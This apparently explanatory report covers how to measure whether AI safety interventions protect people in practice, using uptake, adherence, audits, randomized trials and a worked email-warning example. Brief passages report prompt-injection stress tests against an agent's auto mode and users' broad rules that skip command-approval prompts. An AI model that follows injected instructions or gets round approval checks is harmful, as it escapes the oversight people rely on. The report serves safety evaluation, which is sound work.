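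Some explanations help people judge advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses when a language model showed its reasoning step by step. Radiologists were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors.

Companies can make usage targets harder to game by rewarding the difference between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. On that measure, the detailed interface in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gained only about one percentage point, compared with nine on overall adherence. Designers could still raise their score by testing people on obviously wrong advice, so someone else should choose the test cases.

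## How can realized use be measured?

To measure how well a safety intervention protects people, an organization first has to decide which harm it wants to prevent and which cases could lead to that harm. Suppose an accounting firm's staff sometimes email a client's confidential file to the wrong person, so the firm installs an AI tool that reads outgoing emails and warns the sender if the recipient looks wrong. The harm is a file reaching someone who should not have it, and the cases are all the confidential files that staff email, including those they send from personal accounts or while the tool is off. These files are the denominator for uptake, which is the share that the tool checks. If the firm counted only the files that the tool checked, uptake would always be 100%.

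Clinical trials can lose cases from the denominator too. Of the 10,591 eligible patients who agreed to take part in the Nairobi trial, Agweyu and colleagues excluded 306 who saw clinicians from both groups and 254 who saw several clinicians from the same group. These exclusions made it clear which clinician was responsible for each patient, but patients who need several clinicians may be sicker than average, so the results are less informative about difficult cases.

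### From a warning to a prevented leak

Suppose the firm's staff write 100,000 confidential emails a year, and 1,000 of them would go to the wrong person without a safeguard.

| Stage | Emails to the wrong person | Emails to the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Written, from any account | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Written from a company account, where the tool is present | 950 | 94,050 |
| Tool switched on | 900 | 89,100 |
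| Warning shown | 540 | 900 |
| Warning read | 450 | 750 |
| Warning heeded | 360 | 90 |
| Leak prevented | 320 | – |

The last figure is lower than the one above it because 40 senders canceled the email and then sent the same file to the same person from a personal account. The firm's records would show those cases as successes.

Staff heeded 67% of the correct warnings and only 10% of the false alarms, so they were fairly good at telling them apart. Their overall rate of 31% (450 of 1,440 warnings) looks poor because it combines the two. The firm prevented 320 of 1,000 leaks, so realized protection is 32%.

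The chain also helps the firm decide what to improve. If staff heeded every warning, the firm would prevent about 480 leaks. If the tool detected every wrong recipient and staff behaved as they do now, the firm would prevent about 533. Better detection and better adherence are therefore worth about the same here, which the firm couldn't learn from either the 31% or a benchmark score.

### What each design can show

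Logs can show whether a measure was on, whether it gave a warning and what the user clicked. The time a warning stayed open can also suggest whether the user read it, since nobody reads 60 words in one second. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops held by NIST. Some workshop participants thought developers should make more use of such data. One warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy. Logs still can't show whether a warning was correct, or what would have happened without it.

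An audit can show whether warnings were correct. Experts review a random sample of overrides, ideally without knowing whether harm followed, because a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless. If they judge 40 of 200 overrides wrong, the true share is probably between 15% and 26%. For a firm with 10,000 overrides a year, that means 1,500 to 2,600 wrong ones. The experts should also sample warnings that people accepted and cases with no warning. The Nairobi panel reviewed only red alerts, so it could not tell what the tool had missed.

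With planted test cases, experts don't have to work out the right answer afterwards. Anthropic did this with 1,053 testers, swapping one harmless command for a dangerous one. An organization can also plant wrong advice to find out how often people follow it, much as researchers at Ohio State University recommend. With 100 planted cases, the result is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Planting many more could distort the result, because people pay more attention when danger seems common.

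None of these methods shows how many mistakes people would have corrected without help. To find out, researchers can run the intervention silently for a comparison group, as Penda did with its tool in shadow mode.

If every team will eventually get a safety intervention, an organization can introduce it to one team at a time, in random order. The teams still waiting serve as the comparison group, which helps separate the intervention's effect from other changes, such as a new version of the AI model. This works less well if the teams talk to each other, because waiting teams may learn from those that already have the intervention.

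A randomized trial with a lasting comparison group gives the clearest measure of realized use, but AI makes such trials harder to run. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that developers may update the model partway through and that people in the comparison group may use AI tools without permission. It recommends fixing the model version, monitoring compliance and randomizing whole teams if their members influence each other.

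The guidelines also set a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. At the usual threshold, a trial needs about 3,550 independent cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 30% to 27%. At the stricter threshold, it needs about 6,000. A trial that randomizes whole teams needs even more, because cases handled by the same team tend to resemble each other.

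### Workarounds that leave no record

Some workarounds are visible in places evaluators don't usually check, such as settings files. Anthropic examined the settings files of people who use Claude Code from the command line and found that 49.5% had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. For 5% of users, the rule allowed any command. Another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as rules allowing any Python program. A session with such a rule can start with approval prompts on and hardly ever show one. The earlier figure of 75% of sessions with prompts on therefore overstates how many had effective prompts.

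Other workarounds leave no trace in the software. Rao and colleagues report that employees with an approved AI tool may still take some questions to a personal account. An organization can look for such workarounds by watching people work, which is how researchers found the copied bar codes in hospitals. It can also compare how much people use the official system with and without the measure. If randomly chosen teams with a strict email check send 30% fewer confidential files from company accounts than other teams, many of the missing files have probably gone through other accounts.

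A survey can estimate how many people break a rule without revealing who they are. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Suppose 130 of 200 employees answer "yes" when asked whether they have sent work files from a personal account. About 100 would have answered "yes" because their coin landed heads, so about 30 of the other 100, or 30%, were admitting to it. The coin flips make this estimate less precise, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 17% to 43%.

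The firm can also count the harm itself, however it happened. If clients report every misdirected file they learn of, the total will include leaks from personal accounts, even though those files never passed through the tool.

### The value of an offer and the value of use

Many people who are offered a safety measure don't use it, so a trial can estimate either the effect of offering it or the effect of using it. Suppose a company randomly offers half its staff a tool that checks their work. Staff who are offered the tool use it in 60% of cases. Errors occur in 27% of all their cases, compared with 30% in the comparison group.

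An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone offered the tool with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. By this measure, the effect of the offer is 3 percentage points. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that this kind of analysis keeps the benefits of random assignment and reflects real conditions, but that people who don't adopt a tool dilute its measured effect.

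The complier effect is the benefit in cases where people use the tool because the company offered it. If the offer reduced errors by 3 points overall, and the whole reduction came from the 60% of cases where people used the tool, the reduction in those cases was 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points. Imbens and Angrist (1994) called this the "local average treatment effect". *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993; published in a journal in 1996) sets out the assumptions behind it.

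It may seem simpler to compare people who used the tool with people who did not, but that can be badly misleading. The following figures are consistent with the trial's results:

| Cases in which staff | Share of cases | Errors without the offer | Errors with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool if offered it | 60% | 28% | 23% |
| Would not use it | 40% | 33% | 33% |
| All cases | 100% | 30% | 27% |

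Among staff offered the tool, users made errors in 23% of cases and non-users in 33%. The 10-point gap is twice the tool's real effect, because the people who chose to use it were already more careful.

The complier effect depends on two main assumptions besides random assignment. The first is that the offer affects errors only through use of the tool. If the company also gave everyone in that group a training session that cut errors by 1 point, the tool accounts for only 2 of the 3 points, and using it cuts errors by 3.3 points rather than 5. The second is that nobody would use the tool only if the company did *not* offer it. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) points out that this assumption holds automatically if the comparison group can't get the tool.

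The comparison group can often get a similar tool elsewhere. Suppose its members secretly use an equivalent chatbot in 20% of cases. The offer then raised use by only 40 points, from 20% to 60%, so the benefit of using a tool is 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 points. A company that didn't know about the chatbot would underestimate this benefit by a third.

"Use" should mean that the tool was on, whether or not people followed its advice. A warning can help even when people override it, as the blood-pressure alert did when doctors dismissed it and later did what it recommended. If evaluators counted only the warnings people followed as use, they would credit those warnings with benefits that came from warnings people overrode.

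For the same reason, a "per-protocol" analysis, which usually includes only participants who received the treatment as planned, may not be limited to people who followed the rules. Agweyu and colleagues reported one with the same result as their main analysis, but it excluded only 33 patients, all from the comparison group. It therefore still included patients whose clinicians ignored the alerts, so it can't show how well the tool works when clinicians follow it.

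The two figures suit different decisions. A company deciding whether to offer the tool to more staff should use the 3 points, because some of them won't use it either. An employee who would use the tool should expect about 5 points. Neither figure shows what would happen if the company made the tool compulsory, since that would include the 40% of cases in which people chose not to use it. Those people might benefit more because they make more errors, or less because they would click through the advice. The company would have to run a trial of the compulsory version to find out.

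Low uptake also means that a trial needs many more cases. If staff used this tool in every case and errors fell from 30% to 25%, a trial would need about 1,250 cases in each group, compared with 3,550 at the lower uptake.

### When the harm is rare

A safety intervention can go a long time without a serious failure and still be unsafe. If the chance of a failure in each case is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3 ÷ *n*. After 3,000 cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million cases without a failure.

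The calculation also assumes that the cases resemble later ones and that reviewers recognize failures. Before Penda redesigned its tool, its quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen visits. According to Korom and colleagues, the team rated 99 of the tool's responses and found none unsafe, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. In the later physician review of 1,469 visits, 8% of responses contained harmful recommendations. If the rate had been 8% all along, the chance of finding none in a sample of 99 would have been about 1 in 4,000, so chance can't explain the difference. The later reviewers must have applied a stricter standard or reviewed different kinds of visits.

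Repeated tests also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. In the prompt-injection tests that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts against each of three Claude models failed with auto mode on. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for each model would be below about 0.4%. But the attempts consisted of 72 scenarios tried ten times each. If ten attempts at the same scenario usually end the same way, counting them as 72 cases is safer, and attacks might succeed in up to 4% of similar scenarios.

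Comparing two measures is even harder. A trial would need about 47,000 cases in each group to detect that a safeguard had halved a harm from 1 in 1,000 cases to 1 in 2,000. For catastrophic harms, no ethical trial is large enough. Developers still need benchmarks and stress tests, which test a measure on hundreds of dangerous cases that might take years to occur naturally. They can then combine how well the measure performs in these tests with field data on how often people use and heed it.

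Such tests are most informative when the developer has never seen the test cases. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against Apollo Research's attacks, Apollo tested it on a separate set that Anthropic hadn't seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. In July 2026, NIST started a benchmark program that also hides its test data from developers, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Its first tasks test how well models analyze images, not how people use the models.

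### Field tests of AI systems

NIST's separate ARIA program includes people in its tests. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the program's pilot, in which five organizations submitted seven AI applications. The applications had to discuss a TV series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. NIST tested them with fixed prompts, with people who tried to make them break their rules, and with people who used them more or less normally.

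The three kinds of test could give very different results for the same application. In examples published by NIST (2025), scored on a scale where 10 is the highest risk, one meal planner scored 6.3 with fixed prompts but 2.8 in the field test, while one TV application scored 2.3 and 4.3. The TV task had only three fixed prompts and the meal task had eight, so the exact scores don't mean much. But the differences suggest that a benchmark can make an application look more or less risky than it is in ordinary use.

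Even the field test measured only part of realized use. NIST gave people tasks and told them to use the application, so it could not measure uptake. Afterwards it asked how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the trip, but not whether they did. In 111 of 741 uncalibrated judgments, reviewers also couldn't determine whether the application had broken one of its rules.

In 2026, NIST focused on helping other organizations run their own tests. A March presentation (NIST, 2026) describes ARIA as a source of resources for organizations that want to evaluate their systems, and in September NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until October 6, offers a more general four-stage method for designing tests of an AI system's real-world effects. An organization that follows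 either guide still has to find out how often people use and heed its safeguards.

### Who can see the data

Those best placed to evaluate a safeguard often can't see how people use it. A model's developer may know little about what happens inside a product that another company has built on it, and outside researchers know even less. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent, and that companies may have promised business customers to keep their data private. Removing names may not be enough, because times and other details can still identify someone.

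Privacy rules can also skew the data developers do have. When Anthropic compared serious harm under manual approval and auto mode, it used only sessions from accounts that had let it use their data. Companies that refuse may have more valuable systems to protect and may supervise agents differently. Customers could reduce this problem by running the count themselves and sharing only totals, such as how many warnings staff saw and heeded. Outsiders would then have to trust the count or pay an auditor to check it.

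Getting permission can be slow too. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that an organization can take months to approve even a low-risk study involving people. By then, the developer may have replaced the model.

### A filled-in report

Suppose the accounting firm also tries a stricter safeguard, a more sensitive tool that holds suspicious emails until a colleague releases them. Staff can't switch it off, and some find the delays so annoying that they send files from personal accounts, which have no safeguard. The firm plants 100 cases for each test of strength and adherence, and follows up 100 heeded warnings or refused emails to look for workarounds. It estimates displacement from email volumes and anonymous surveys. Figures in brackets are approximate 95% ranges.

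| Per 100,000 confidential emails, 1,000 of them to the wrong person | Warning | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Tested strength | 60% (50–69%) | 90% (83–94%) |
| Displacement to personal accounts | 5% (2–10%) | 30% (15–50%) |
| Uptake, as a share of all emails | 90% (85–93%) | 70% (50–85%) |
| Adherence when the tool is right | 67% (57–75%) | 79% (70–86%) |
| Adherence when the tool is wrong | 10% (6–17%) | 20% (13–29%) |
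| Workarounds after a warning or refusal | 11% (6–19%) | 10% (6–17%) |
| Correct emails stopped | About 90 | About 420 |
| Realized protection | 32% (25–39%) | 45% (32–58%) |

For the hold, adherence is how often the colleague refuses to release an email. Realized protection is the product of uptake, tested strength, adherence when the intervention is right, and the share of cases without a later workaround. Displacement has no separate term because uptake already accounts for it.

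The hold probably protects more, but the ranges overlap, mostly because the firm doesn't know what share of emails has moved to personal accounts. If that share were about 50% instead of 30%, the two safeguards would prevent the same number of leaks. More benchmark tests would hardly reduce that uncertainty, so the firm should measure displacement next.

The choice between the hold and the warning should also take into account the correct emails that each one stops. On the central estimates, the hold prevents 130 more leaks than the warning but stops 330 more correct emails. Counting only those two effects, the hold is better if a leak does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as wrongly stopping an email.
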